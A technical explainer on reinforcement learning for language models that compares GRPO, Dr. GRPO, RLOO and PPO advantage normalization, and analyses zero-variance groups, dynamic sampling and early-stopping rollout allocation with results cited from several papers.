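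The division can also magnify the checker's mistakes. If all eight programs are correct but the checker wrongly rejects one, GRPO gives that program an advantage of −2.65, compared with −0.88 under Dr. GRPO. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) analyzes the more general case where each reward is a true value plus random noise. If the attempts in a group are about equally good, most of the variation between their rewards is noise, and the division enlarges it to the size of a real signal. Removing the division improved the quality and variety of responses when the rewards came from a learned reward model, whose scores can differ by tiny amounts. It made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise.

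GRPO as first published also divides each attempt's contribution by the number of tokens in the attempt, and Dr. GRPO removes this division too. With the division, a short passing attempt gets a stronger push per token than a long one, and a long failing attempt gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one. The model can therefore learn to write long wrong answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't include it.

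Dr. GRPO was compared with GRPO by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B with each method on MATH questions, using a binary reward. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had almost stopped improving. Under Dr. GRPO, their length leveled off, and wrong answers on five mathematics benchmarks were much shorter than under GRPO. Reasoning performance was about the same. A version of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B with additional mathematical pretraining showed a similar difference in length. These experiments removed both divisions together, and the benefit was in length, which the division by token count affects directly. They therefore provide little evidence about whether the difficulty weighting does any harm.

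Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested the standard deviation separately by training Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on sets of mathematics problems of different difficulty. On the easy set, where most attempts pass, removing the standard deviation made training more stable and more effective. But they removed the standard deviation of the whole batch, so the test was more about the size of the updates than the balance between problems. They recommend subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation, which keeps the relative weights of Dr. GRPO.

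*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports the largest loss from the division. It used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an average accuracy of 0.60 with the division and 0.85 without it, and its pass@32 was 0.86 with the division and 0.94 without it. A model with 3 billion parameters showed no such loss, scoring 0.86 with the division and 0.84 without it.

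Difficulty weighting is unlikely to explain the whole gap in the smaller model. After an initial phase with larger groups, the training used groups of four. With binary rewards, dividing by the standard deviation of a mixed group of that size multiplies its advantages by 2.0 or 2.3, so the relative weights hardly change. The division may have hurt the smaller model in another way, such as by making its updates larger overall.

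### The case for keeping the division

Extra weight on problems that the model rarely solves may be useful if a trainer cares about them. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 problems, with starting difficulties drawn from Big-Math, and trained each for 150 steps with groups of eight. GRPO raised the average success probability on the hardest quarter to 0.99, while Dr. GRPO raised it to 0.88. Part of this lead may come from larger steps, since GRPO's division at least doubles every advantage. Each simulated problem also had its own parameter, so progress on one could never set back another, whereas in a language model it can.

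Another argument concerns how much the number of passes in a group varies by chance, which depends on p. Statisticians have long used the arcsine of the square root to convert proportions to a scale on which this variation is about the same for every p. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that GRPO's objective is this same transformation, but they leave open whether that makes training more stable.

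In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) give a third argument, based on curvature, the rate at which a slope changes as the parameters move. Where curvature is high, a long step can overshoot because the slope measured at the start soon becomes inaccurate. They prove that in a simplified model, the curvature of a problem's success probability p is at most proportional to p(1 − p). It can therefore be high for problems of medium difficulty but must be low for very easy or very hard ones. Dividing by the standard deviation allows longer steps on the very easy and very hard problems, where overshooting is less likely.

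The proof assumes that each problem has only one correct response and that the trainer knows the exact slopes. The result for ordinary GRPO also requires that updates for different problems don't interfere with each other. In a real training run, Ge and colleagues found that the updates were nearly independent at first but became increasingly linked.

Their experiments changed only the divisor. Every method used the same number of attempts per problem, subtracted the group mean and used the same optimizer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with eight attempts at each problem. The methods performed alike for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, GRPO was more accurate on the training problems than the version without the division, by about 3 percentage points on an easy set and about 7 on a hard one. The gap then narrowed but didn't close.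 GRPO also did better than a version that divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so its advantage didn't come only from larger updates.

With the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, the result depended on the training problems. When the model trained on the harder levels of MATH, GRPO again scored higher after a while on separate competition problems, but this was a single run. When it trained on all levels of MATH, most of which it could already solve, the methods' final scores differed by no more than the normal variation between three runs. Ge and colleagues had predicted this. Dividing by each group's standard deviation changes the balance between problems only if the groups that still contain both verdicts differ in their success rates.

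Another result in favor of the division comes from training with two rewards. *GDPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for the right format. Over five runs, GRPO with the division produced the right format 76% of the time, while the version without it never did. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 30.2% with the division and 29.3% without. The difference in format shows that the division can affect how rewards on different scales combine, a problem that doesn't arise with a single pass/fail verdict.

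### How much the choice matters

Several direct comparisons found almost no difference. In *Magistral* (2025), the company Mistral tried dividing by each group's standard deviation, dividing by the standard deviation of each minibatch (the portion of a batch used for one update), and not dividing at all. Neither the evaluation results nor the growth in response length differed significantly. Mistral chose the minibatch version because of the argument about difficulty bias, though its own runs gave no evidence that the bias did harm.

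*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a small test on GSM8K with a 1-billion-parameter model. After 80 steps, two runs with Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4%, while standard GRPO reached 52.6%. The two Dr. GRPO runs differed from each other by about as much as they differed from GRPO.

For code, the binary-reward runs by Li and colleagues provide a clean comparison of GRPO and RLOO, because the two methods differed only in how they computed the advantage. RLOO scored 0.4 points higher on pass@1 and 1.2 points higher on pass@16. The 1.2-point difference is about five of the 403 test problems.

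The two large effects, on GSM8K and Countdown, are in opposite directions, and both come from models with 1.5 billion parameters. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that the division raises or lowers accuracy. One would expect small differences with binary rewards and groups of eight, because the division can change the relative weight of two mixed groups by no more than a factor of 1.5. The division could matter more with larger groups, which allow more extreme weights.

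### What a value function would add

Unlike GRPO, RLOO and Dr. GRPO, PPO can give different advantages to tokens in the same attempt. Its value model, also called a value function, uses the problem and the tokens written so far to estimate the chance that the attempt will pass. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the change in this estimate when the language model adds the token.

Suppose a model is writing a program for the odd-numbers problem, and the value function estimates a 0.25 chance of success at the start. The estimate stays about the same while the model writes the function's name and opening lines, then drops almost to zero when the model writes a loop that counts positions from one. The tokens that set the starting position get a strongly negative advantage, while the harmless tokens before them get an advantage near zero. GRPO would give all of these tokens an advantage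 of −0.58 if two of eight attempts passed.

PPO usually uses Generalized Advantage Estimation, which combines changes in the estimated value over many tokens with the final verdict. Liu, Chen and colleagues show that a baseline may depend on all the tokens written so far without changing the average direction of the update, as long as it doesn't depend on the next token. The mean reward of a group estimates the value function only before the first token.

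Many systems omit the value function because of its overhead. Ge and colleagues note that it requires more memory and makes the software more complicated. It also has to learn from the same sparse feedback, with only one verdict at the end of an attempt to train its predictions at thousands of intermediate points. Wherever those predictions are wrong, PPO may credit or blame the wrong tokens. Ge and colleagues cite earlier work in which RLOO and other methods without a value function often matched or outperformed PPO. That work concerned aligning language models, so its results may not hold for long attempts at mathematics or code.

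GRPO is simpler than PPO, but it has to sample a group of attempts for every problem, whereas PPO can learn from a single attempt. PPO can also produce nonzero advantages when every attempt passes or every attempt fails, because it compares each attempt with a value function's prediction instead of with the rest of the group.

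## When every attempt in a group gets the same verdict

When every attempt in a group passes or every attempt fails, each reward equals the group's mean, so all the advantages are zero. Researchers call this a zero-variance group. Switching from GRPO to Dr. GRPO or RLOO doesn't help, because they also compare each reward only with others in the group. In training runs with eight attempts per problem, roughly 40% to 60% of groups have zero variance.

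### How often it happens

If one attempt passes with probability p, all G attempts pass with probability p^G, since they are independent draws from the same model. All G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The two outcomes exclude each other, so

probability of a zero-variance group = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success probability p | All 8 pass | All 8 fail | Zero variance, G = 8 | Zero variance, G = 16 | Zero variance, G = 64 |
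|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | <0.1% | 92% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.05 | <0.1% | 66% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.25 | <0.1% | 10% | 10% | 1% | <0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 0.9 | 43% | <0.1% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 92% | <0.1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Codex solved the odd-numbers problem with probability 0.17, so in 23% of groups of eight, every attempt would get the same verdict. For the HumanEval problem it solved with probability 0.005, this would happen in 96% of groups.

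A model's average success rate is a poor predictor of how many groups will have zero variance. If the model has a 50% chance of solving each training problem, fewer than 1% of groups of eight have zero variance. If it has a 99% chance on half of the problems and a 1% chance on the other half, its average is still 50%, but 92% of groups have zero variance.

The success rates in Big-Math also cluster near 0% and 100%. Llama-3.1-8B failed all 64 recorded attempts on 4.0% of the problems and passed all 64 on 7.2%. From these records, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would have zero variance. When they drew groups of eight from the recorded attempts instead of using the formula, they got 43%.

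Logs from actual training runs, all using groups of eight attempts, show similar or higher rates. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, trained two Qwen3 models on 17,398 mathematics problems and on 6,400 logic puzzles. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, analyzed the log of a GRPO run on MATH. Zhai and Wang (2026), in *Selective Rollout*, trained a model to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulation where it reads room descriptions and types its actions.

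| Training problems | Model | Zero-variance groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | 54% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 47% |
| Logic puzzles | Qwen3-1.7B | 63% |
| Logic puzzles | Qwen3-4B | 57% |
| MATH | not specified here | 59% |
| ALFWorld tasks | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | about 40% |

The larger Qwen3 model had fewer zero-variance groups on both sets, probably because it occasionally solved problems that the smaller one always failed.

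### From all-fail to all-pass

As a model learns a problem, its groups change from mostly all-fail to mixed, and later to mostly all-pass, so better performance can mean more feedback or less. Ellison and colleagues give an example in which the model's success probability rises from 0.05 to 0.20 on a harder problem and from 0.55 to 0.92 on an easier one. With groups of eight, the chance of a mixed group rises from 34% to 83% for the harder problem but falls from 99% to 49% for the easier one.

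Across a whole training set, the share of zero-variance groups depends on how many problems are moving towards uniform verdicts and how many towards mixed ones. In the MATH run, this share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% at the end. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 problems, it rose towards 100% as the success probabilities approached 1.

In real runs, the share of problems with only passing attempts may not reach 100%. In the published log of DAPO, a 2025 training system, this share rises and then levels off below that. Bay and Yearick can reproduce the curve by assuming that the Big-Math problems gradually become easier for the model. But a generic leveling-off curve fits the log slightly better, so the match doesn't confirm the details of their account.

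Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs on one or a few processors, describes how groups with identical verdicts can mislead someone training a model. The model eventually passes every attempt at the problems it has mastered, while still failing every attempt at the hardest ones. The average reward then flattens, as it would if the model had reached the limit of its ability. The model might still be able to learn the remaining problems, but the verdicts no longer give it a signal to learn from.

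### Effects on a training run

Most of the computation for a zero-variance group goes into generating its attempts. In ALFWorld, an attempt can take 30 actions, each requiring a separate call to the model, so a group of eight can require 240 calls. Zhai and Wang found that generation took about 95% of the running time. In the MATH run, zero-variance groups used more than 46 million tokens.

If every attempt gets the same verdict in 40% of groups, getting one mixed group, with both passes and failures, takes about 1.7 times as many attempts as it would if all groups were mixed. For a very hard problem with a success probability of 0.01, a trainer needs on average 13 groups of eight, or just over 100 attempts, to get one mixed group.

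Zero-variance groups also leave fewer groups to average over. Ellison and colleagues used batches of 64 problems. For Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics, about 29 problems per batch produced a mixed group, and this number varied by about four from batch to batch by chance. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent measurements, so an update based on 29 mixed groups is about 1.5 times as noisy, relative to its size, as one based on 64.

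The update can also become smaller, because many trainers average the loss over all attempts in the batch. An attempt with zero advantage adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the divisor. If 40% of the attempts have zero advantage, the average gradient is 60% as large as it would be without them.

Zhai and Wang measured this effect by stopping some groups whose attempts began with nearly the same actions and leaving them out of the batch. The share of attempts with nonzero advantage rose from about 60% to 72%, which should have increased the gradient by a factor of 1.20. The measured factor was 1.16. After 60 rounds of training, the model completed 44.0% of unseen tasks, compared with 41.5% in the ordinary runs. With four runs of each kind, this difference could be chance.

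Zhai and Wang's suggestion that larger updates led to the better result is doubtful, because they used the AdamW optimizer, which divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes. A steady 16% increase in the gradient would therefore largely cancel out.

### What still moves the model

When the advantage is zero, the verdicts don't affect the update, but the training objective may contain other terms. A KL penalty pulls the model towards a reference model, usually the base model. Some trainers also add an entropy bonus, which encourages the model to keep its choice of next token varied. Neither term depends on whether an attempt passed, so both still apply to zero-variance groups.

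*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates the effect of the KL penalty. The researchers had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B attempt each problem 512 times and found 190 MATH problems that it either always passed or always failed. They then ran GRPO on these problems and compared the result with training on ordinary MATH problems. The rewards produced no advantage, so the KL penalty dominated the updates. The researchers concluded that training on such problems mainly keeps the model close to the reference and does little to improve it.

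One of the measurements, the average advantage, is weak evidence for this, because GRPO's advantages also sum to zero in mixed groups. The formula already shows that each advantage in a zero-variance group is zero. The penalty for moving away from the reference model dominates in these groups only because no other term contributes to the update. Its weight in the experiment was just 0.001, and it has no effect while the model is still identical to the reference. In an ordinary run, mixed groups on other problems first move the model away from the reference, and the penalty on zero-variance groups then pulls it back slightly.

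The loss curve doesn't reliably show whether the verdicts are having any effect. Verma points out that if every group in a batch has zero variance and the objective has no other terms, the loss is exactly 0. With a KL penalty, the loss can keep changing even though the model is learning nothing from its attempts.

### Sampling larger groups

The most direct remedy is to sample more attempts per problem. Unless p is 0 or 1, a larger group is more likely to contain both verdicts. For Big-Math, Bay and Yearick calculate that the zero-variance share falls from 59% with groups of 4 to 44% with 8, 32% with 16, 23% with 32 and 17% with 64.

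The estimated minimum is 11.2%, the share of problems on which all 64 recorded attempts got the same verdict. This is probably too high, because a problem with a success probability of 0.01 fails 64 times in a row more than half the time. A larger group would include a pass on some of these problems.

Bay and Yearick also derive how large a group must be before GRPO's average update comes close to the one that a very large group would produce. In their one-parameter case, the size of an update equals the group's standard deviation, which approaches √(p(1 − p)) as the group grows. In a small group, the share of passes varies by chance around p. Because the square-root curve bends downward, the average standard deviation over many small groups is lower than √(p(1 − p)). Replacing the curve near p with a parabola gives

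average update / large-group update ≈ 1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p))

For a tolerated shortfall e, the trainer therefore needs about

G = 1/(8 e p(1 − p))

The table compares this estimate with the exact group size.

| Success probability p | 95% of the large-group update, estimate | 95%, exact | 99%, estimate | 99%, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 50 | 51 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 12 | 14 | 60 | 61 |
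| 0.1 or 0.9 | 28 | 36 | 139 | 144 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 53 | 69 | 263 | 273 |

A problem the model solves 5% of the time needs about six times as many attempts as one it solves half the time. A single group size for all problems is therefore larger than necessary for moderately hard problems and too small for very easy or very hard ones.

The approximation fails for small groups when p is close to 0 or 1, because the parabola doesn't account for the many groups whose standard deviation is exactly 0. With eight attempts at p = 0.05, it gives 67% of the large-group update, but the exact figure is 54%. At p = 0.01 it gives a negative percentage, which is impossible. If p is exactly 0 or 1, changing the group size doesn't help.

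This shortfall also applies only to GRPO's version of the advantage, which divides by the standard deviation. Without that division, the average update in the one-parameter case is p(1 − p)(G − 1)/G. Groups of eight then give 7/8 of the large-group update at every p, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference. For a hard problem, though, the updates are still noisy because most are zero and a few are large.

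Larger groups are less likely to have zero variance, but the same number of attempts produces fewer mixed groups. At the Big-Math rates, 6,400 attempts make 800 groups of eight, of which about 450 are mixed, or 100 groups of 64, of which about 83 are mixed. Each larger group gives a more reliable comparison between passes and failures, but it takes up attempts that a trainer could use on other problems.

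### Telling all-pass and all-fail groups apart

Every attempt in an all-pass or all-fail group has zero advantage, but the two kinds of group call for different responses. Of 100 ALFWorld groups that Zhai and Wang collected before training, 14 were all-pass and 25 were all-fail. Verma recommends logging the two shares separately, because a trainer who sees only the total can't tell whether the problems are too easy or too hard.

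An all-pass group usually means the model has mastered the problem, but a weak check can produce the same result. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes a geometry problem that the model answered with the number 40 and no reasoning. The checker accepted the answer because the number was right, so eight such answers would be logged as an all-pass group. When the researchers trained the model on this problem alone for 58 steps, its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

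An all-fail group may contain correct answers if the answer key is wrong. One problem in the same paper is to find how much Henry spent on pills over 14 days. At $41 a day, the total is $574, but the key gives 41, so a model that reasons correctly will fail every time. If eight attempts produce the same answer and it doesn't match the key, the trainer should check the key.

A token limit can also make every attempt fail. In Verma's first run on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every response. With a limit of 1,024, only about 3% were cut off, and the reward eventually reached 2.96 out of a maximum of about 3. The initial failures came from the token limit, not from the difficulty of the puzzles or the training algorithm.

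Cut-off responses don't always have much effect on which problems a model appears to rarely solve. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1,023 MATH problems with 128 attempts each. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens reduced the share of cut-off responses from 9.6% to 3.2%. They listed the problems the model solved at most 10% of the time under each limit, and 90% of the problems on either list were on both. Two evaluations with the same limit agreed on 88%, so raising the limit made no more difference than chance.

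If the checker and the token limit are sound, the problems may be too hard. Verma describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0 for 156 steps because the model never solved any of its training problems. In another run, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on difficult competition mathematics, and about 70% of the steps contained only all-fail groups. Verma nearly stopped the run, but in the steps with mixed groups, the average reward was 0.48 and the model was improving. Sampling a few groups before training can show whether there are any passes to learn from.

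Even repeated all-fail groups don't prove that a problem is beyond the model. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, all eight attempts in a group will still fail about 6% of the time. Chakma and colleagues examined 218 difficult problems that an earlier study had excluded because at least one of five training runs recorded no reward for them. In a later evaluation with 128 attempts per problem, the model solved 116 of the problems at least once. Permanently removing problems after a few all-fail groups may therefore discard many that the model can already solve occasionally.

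## Discarding uninformative groups and sampling more

When a group has zero variance, the trainer can discard it and sample another problem in its place. This method, called dynamic sampling, fills every batch with groups that contain both passes and failures. A discarded problem stays in the training set, so the model may attempt it again later. Dynamic sampling wastes compute because the trainer generates all of a group's attempts before discarding it. Some newer methods reduce this waste by stopping partway through a group.

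### The sampling loop

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes dynamic sampling as one part of a larger training system. To collect B mixed groups, the software follows these steps:

1. Draw a set of problems and sample G attempts at each one from the current model.
2. Run the checker on every attempt.
3. Keep the groups with at least one pass and at least one fail, and discard the rest.
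4. If there are fewer than B groups so far, go back to the first step.
5. Compute the advantages and update the model.

The model doesn't change until the batch is full, so every group in the batch comes from the same version of it.

This loop could run for a very long time if the model solves almost none or almost all of its training problems, so training software limits the number of rounds. The example settings in NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* allow ten rounds of generation. If the batch still isn't full, the program stops with an error, and NVIDIA advises changing the batch settings or reconsidering the difficulty of the problems. The example in Swift's *DAPO*, a guide to another training library, allows three rounds of resampling.

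A round can also produce too many mixed groups. NVIDIA's example needs 512 groups per batch but draws 1,536 problems at once. If 56% of the groups are mixed, the round produces about 860 mixed groups, and the software discards almost 350 of them. Drawing 512 problems at a time would discard fewer groups, but filling the batch would take two consecutive rounds. NVIDIA recommends smaller draws if a single round is always enough and the surplus often exceeds half a batch.

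### The gain reported for DAPO

The DAPO researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They had rewritten the problems so that every answer was a whole number, which is easy to check. Each batch had 512 problems with 16 attempts per problem, and an attempt could be up to 20,480 tokens long. Starting from GRPO, they added one component at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 evaluations.

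| Training method | AIME 2024, percent | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 | |
| + leaving cut-off attempts out of the update | 36 | +6 |
| + a higher upper limit for clipping | 38 | +2 |
| + a gradual penalty for very long attempts | 41 | +3 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 | +1 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 | +8 |

Dynamic sampling accounts for 8 of the 20 points, more than any other component. But the researchers added the components in only one order, with dynamic sampling last, so the table doesn't show how much dynamic sampling would add to plain GRPO. The higher clipping limit, for example, makes the model's attempts more varied, which could affect how many groups contain both passes and failures.

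AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so 8 points equal 2.4 problems. Repeating the evaluation 32 times reduces the noise from sampling attempts, but it doesn't show how much the score would vary between training runs. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) left AIME 2024 out of its experiments because the results were too noisy.

In a separate comparison, *DAPO* describes the benefit of dynamic sampling as reaching the same performance faster, not as reaching a higher final score.

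### What a full batch costs

If a share m of groups is mixed, the trainer must sample B/m groups on average to get B mixed ones. When 44% of groups have zero variance, as Bay and Yearick calculated for Big-Math with eight attempts per problem, m is 0.56 and the trainer must generate 1/0.56, or about 1.8, times as many attempts per batch. In the MATH run where the zero-variance share reached 62%, the factor would have been 2.6 by the end. The discarded groups add to the compute needed to generate and check attempts, but not to the compute needed to update the model.

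Fewer training steps don't necessarily mean less computation. DAPO surpassed DeepSeek's earlier result of 47% with the same base model in half as many steps. That comparison reflects all of DAPO's changes, not only dynamic sampling, and the step count excludes the attempts that the trainer discarded. If 56% of groups contain both passes and failures, dynamic sampling reduces total generation only if it needs fewer than 56% of the steps that training without it would need.

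The effect on running time depends on the hardware. *DAPO* reports that dynamic sampling didn't significantly change overall training time. It notes that when all processors must wait for the longest attempts to finish, those attempts largely determine how long generation takes. Additional short attempts can then run on processors that would otherwise be idle. This requires spare capacity, and it helps less if the extra groups need a second round, which has to wait for its own longest attempts. In *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026), where each run used a single processor, dynamic sampling generated about 4 times as many attempts as ordinary GRPO and took 3.9 times as long.

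### Stopping before the group is complete

The first few verdicts often show whether a group is worth finishing. Once a group contains both a pass and a fail, it will stay mixed regardless of the remaining results. After several identical verdicts, the group is less likely to end up mixed. Sequential allocation uses the verdicts so far to decide whether to keep sampling a problem or move on to another.

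Nomand and colleagues propose a version called SARA (Sequential Adaptive Rollout Allocation). It makes two attempts at each problem, then adds one at a time. To estimate whether a group will be mixed, SARA initially treats every success probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under that assumption, the chance that n attempts all fail is 1/(n + 1), and the chance that a full group of G attempts all fail is 1/(G + 1). After n failures in a row, the remaining attempts will therefore also fail with probability (n + 1)/(G + 1), which gives

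probability that the full group will be mixed = (G − n)/(G + 1)

The same formula applies after n passes in a row. For groups of eight, the probability is 0.67 after two identical verdicts, 0.56 after three and 0.44 after four. SARA abandons a problem when the probability falls below a threshold. In the main experiments the threshold is 0.45, so SARA stops after four identical verdicts and uses the remaining attempts on new problems.

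The number of attempts needed to reach a decision follows from the success probability p. SARA needs another attempt after the first n only if those n all had the same verdict, which happens with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. With a limit of four attempts, the expected number is

1 + (p + (1 − p)) + (p² + (1 − p)²) + (p³ + (1 − p)³)

For the odd-numbers problem, with p = 0.17, this is about 3.3. At p = 0.5 it is 2.75, although the paper gives 2. It is almost 4 for a problem the model hardly ever solves.

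Since the result never exceeds 4, the formula suggests a saving of at least half compared with generating eight attempts for every problem. The measured saving was only 22%, partly because the formula includes only the attempts needed for a decision, whereas SARA by default completes every mixed group to eight attempts. This makes the comparison between passes and failures more reliable, but saves no attempts on mixed groups.

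The formula also leaves out the mixed groups that SARA loses by stopping early. If the first four attempts at the odd-numbers problem fail, there is a 53% chance that at least one of the next four would pass. At this difficulty, completing every group takes an average of 10.3 attempts per mixed group, while stopping after four identical verdicts takes 11.6. Stopping early never reduces this average at any fixed success probability between 0 and 1.

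SARA saves attempts because the model solves some problems more often than others. Suppose the model solves half of its problems 50% of the time and never solves the other half. Completing every group then takes about 16 attempts per mixed group, and SARA reduces this to 13 by making fewer attempts at the problems the model never solves. In the experiments, more than 91% of the groups that SARA abandoned would have ended with identical verdicts.

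The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 300 steps on MATH. Accuracy is the average over five mathematics benchmarks. The predictive method chooses problems by their expected difficulty before sampling any attempts.

| Method | Accuracy, percent | Attempts, millions | Relative processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 46.5 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Predictive method | 53.1 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
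| SARA | 53.3 | 0.49 | 3.0 |
| Dynamic sampling | 54.0 | 0.63 | 3.9 |
| SARA with the predictive method | 54.9 | 0.21 | 1.4 |

SARA used fewer attempts than dynamic sampling but was slightly less accurate. The predictive method was nearly as accurate as SARA with less than a third of the attempts, so SARA seems more useful as an addition to prediction than as a replacement for it. The differences of about a point between the last four methods are uncertain. A second table in the paper gives slightly different averages for the same methods, with SARA at 53.1% and the predictive method at 53.2%.

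*Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) describes another stopping rule, in which sampling proceeds in stages and ends as soon as the model produces a correct attempt. This saves attempts on easy problems, but the model still uses the full allowance on problems it always fails. The group also has zero variance if every attempt in the first stage passes.

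When attempts are long, a trainer can stop a group before any verdict is available. Zhai and Wang did this with household tasks, stopping a group if the first 10 actions were nearly the same across its attempts. In a test on 100 tasks, their rule stopped 20 groups, 19 of which had identical verdicts when allowed to finish. Generation took 13% less time. In full training runs, the total time fell by 11%.

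### Does filtering improve the final model?

In GRPO, discarding a zero-variance group has little effect by itself, because its advantages are already zero. Suppose a trainer samples 914 groups, of which 512 are mixed. Without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, training on all 914 groups sums the same gradients as training on only the 512 mixed ones. Averaging over more groups makes the gradient smaller, but AdamW largely cancels this difference in scale. Dynamic sampling is therefore nearly the same as ordinary GRPO with a larger batch that grows as mixed groups become rarer.

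In the comparison by Nomand and colleagues, dynamic sampling raised accuracy from 46.5% to 54.0%, but it used about four times as many attempts as ordinary GRPO. Only about 26% of ordinary groups were mixed, so an ordinary batch of 64 groups contained about 17 that the model could learn from. More attempts might have helped just as much without filtering. A fair test would give both methods the same number of attempts, for example by letting ordinary GRPO use larger batches or train for longer.

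In *Cost-Aware Learning*, Mohri, Globerson and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from discarding uninformative groups, even though they sampled extra attempts to keep the batches full. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on DAPO's problems and compared the best version of the model from each run. Ordinary GRPO averaged 71.2% over four mathematics benchmarks, and dynamic sampling averaged 70.6%. On AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, GRPO scored 61.3% and dynamic sampling scored 58.1%. Scores on the other three benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 points.

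Mohri and colleagues mainly studied a different method, which selects attempts for the update by their advantage and length. Both variants they tested also scored higher on average without filtering, by 4.2 and 0.4 points. They then left filtering out of their experiments with larger models. These results come from one small model, so they don't rule out a benefit elsewhere, but they show that a full batch of mixed groups doesn't guarantee a better model.

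Xiong and colleagues asked how much a model loses if it learns only from its successes. In rejection sampling, the trainer discards every failed attempt and trains the model to imitate the passing ones, so an all-fail group contributes nothing, while an all-pass group contributes all of its attempts. The researchers compared a basic version, RAFT, and an improved one, RAFT++, which adds the probability ratio and clipping that GRPO uses, with GRPO itself and with plain REINFORCE, which multiplies each attempt's update by its raw reward. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks for the untrained base model and for each method, trained with four attempts per problem.

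| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, percent | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| REINFORCE without zero-variance groups | 56.4 | 28.5 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models. It learned faster at first, but after about 100 iterations its progress slowed and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues think the likely cause is that its attempts had become much less varied by then. Training against failed attempts seems to keep a model exploring for longer.

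Removing zero-variance groups raised REINFORCE's score by 2.5 points on one model and 4.3 on the other. In further experiments with the Llama model, removing the all-fail groups produced most of the improvement, and removing only the all-pass groups did little. Xiong and colleagues concluded that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE is that it ignores all-fail groups.

This result doesn't show that removing all-fail groups improves GRPO. The researchers gave failed attempts a reward of −1, and plain REINFORCE subtracts no baseline, so in an all-fail group it lowers the probability of every attempt without any successful one to learn from. GRPO already gives these attempts an advantage of zero, and its scores were within 0.1 points of filtered REINFORCE's.

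One of their results also suggests that all-fail groups aren't the whole reason for the difference between REINFORCE and GRPO. Subtracting the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward in REINFORCE gives every attempt in an all-fail group an advantage of zero, which has the same effect as removing the group. But this version didn't improve the reward during training, and it moved the model farther from its starting point.

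If the objective includes a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, filtering also removes zero-variance groups from these terms, which would otherwise still apply to them. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on hard problems, its choice of tokens could become more and more random until training was unstable. Excluding zero-variance groups from both terms reduced the instability but didn't eliminate it.

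Most of these experiments were short or used small models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters for up to 100,000 processor hours. Their recipe filters out zero-variance groups, and they tested each component of the recipe by leaving it out of a 16,000-hour run. They found that a method that leads in a short run can fall behind in a longer one. Many common changes to the algorithm affected how quickly the model approached its maximum performance but hardly changed the maximum. If filtering has an advantage after a few hundred steps, that advantage could therefore disappear later.

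### Which problems remain in the batch

Filtering makes the mix of problems in a batch differ from that in the training set. With groups of eight, a problem that the model solves 25% of the time produces a mixed group in 90% of cases, while one that it solves 1% of the time does so in only 8%. If the trainer draws both equally often, the easier problem appears in the final batches about 12 times as often. With groups of 16, the ratio falls to about 7. SARA's rule of stopping after four identical verdicts raises it to about 17, because hard problems get fewer chances to produce a pass.

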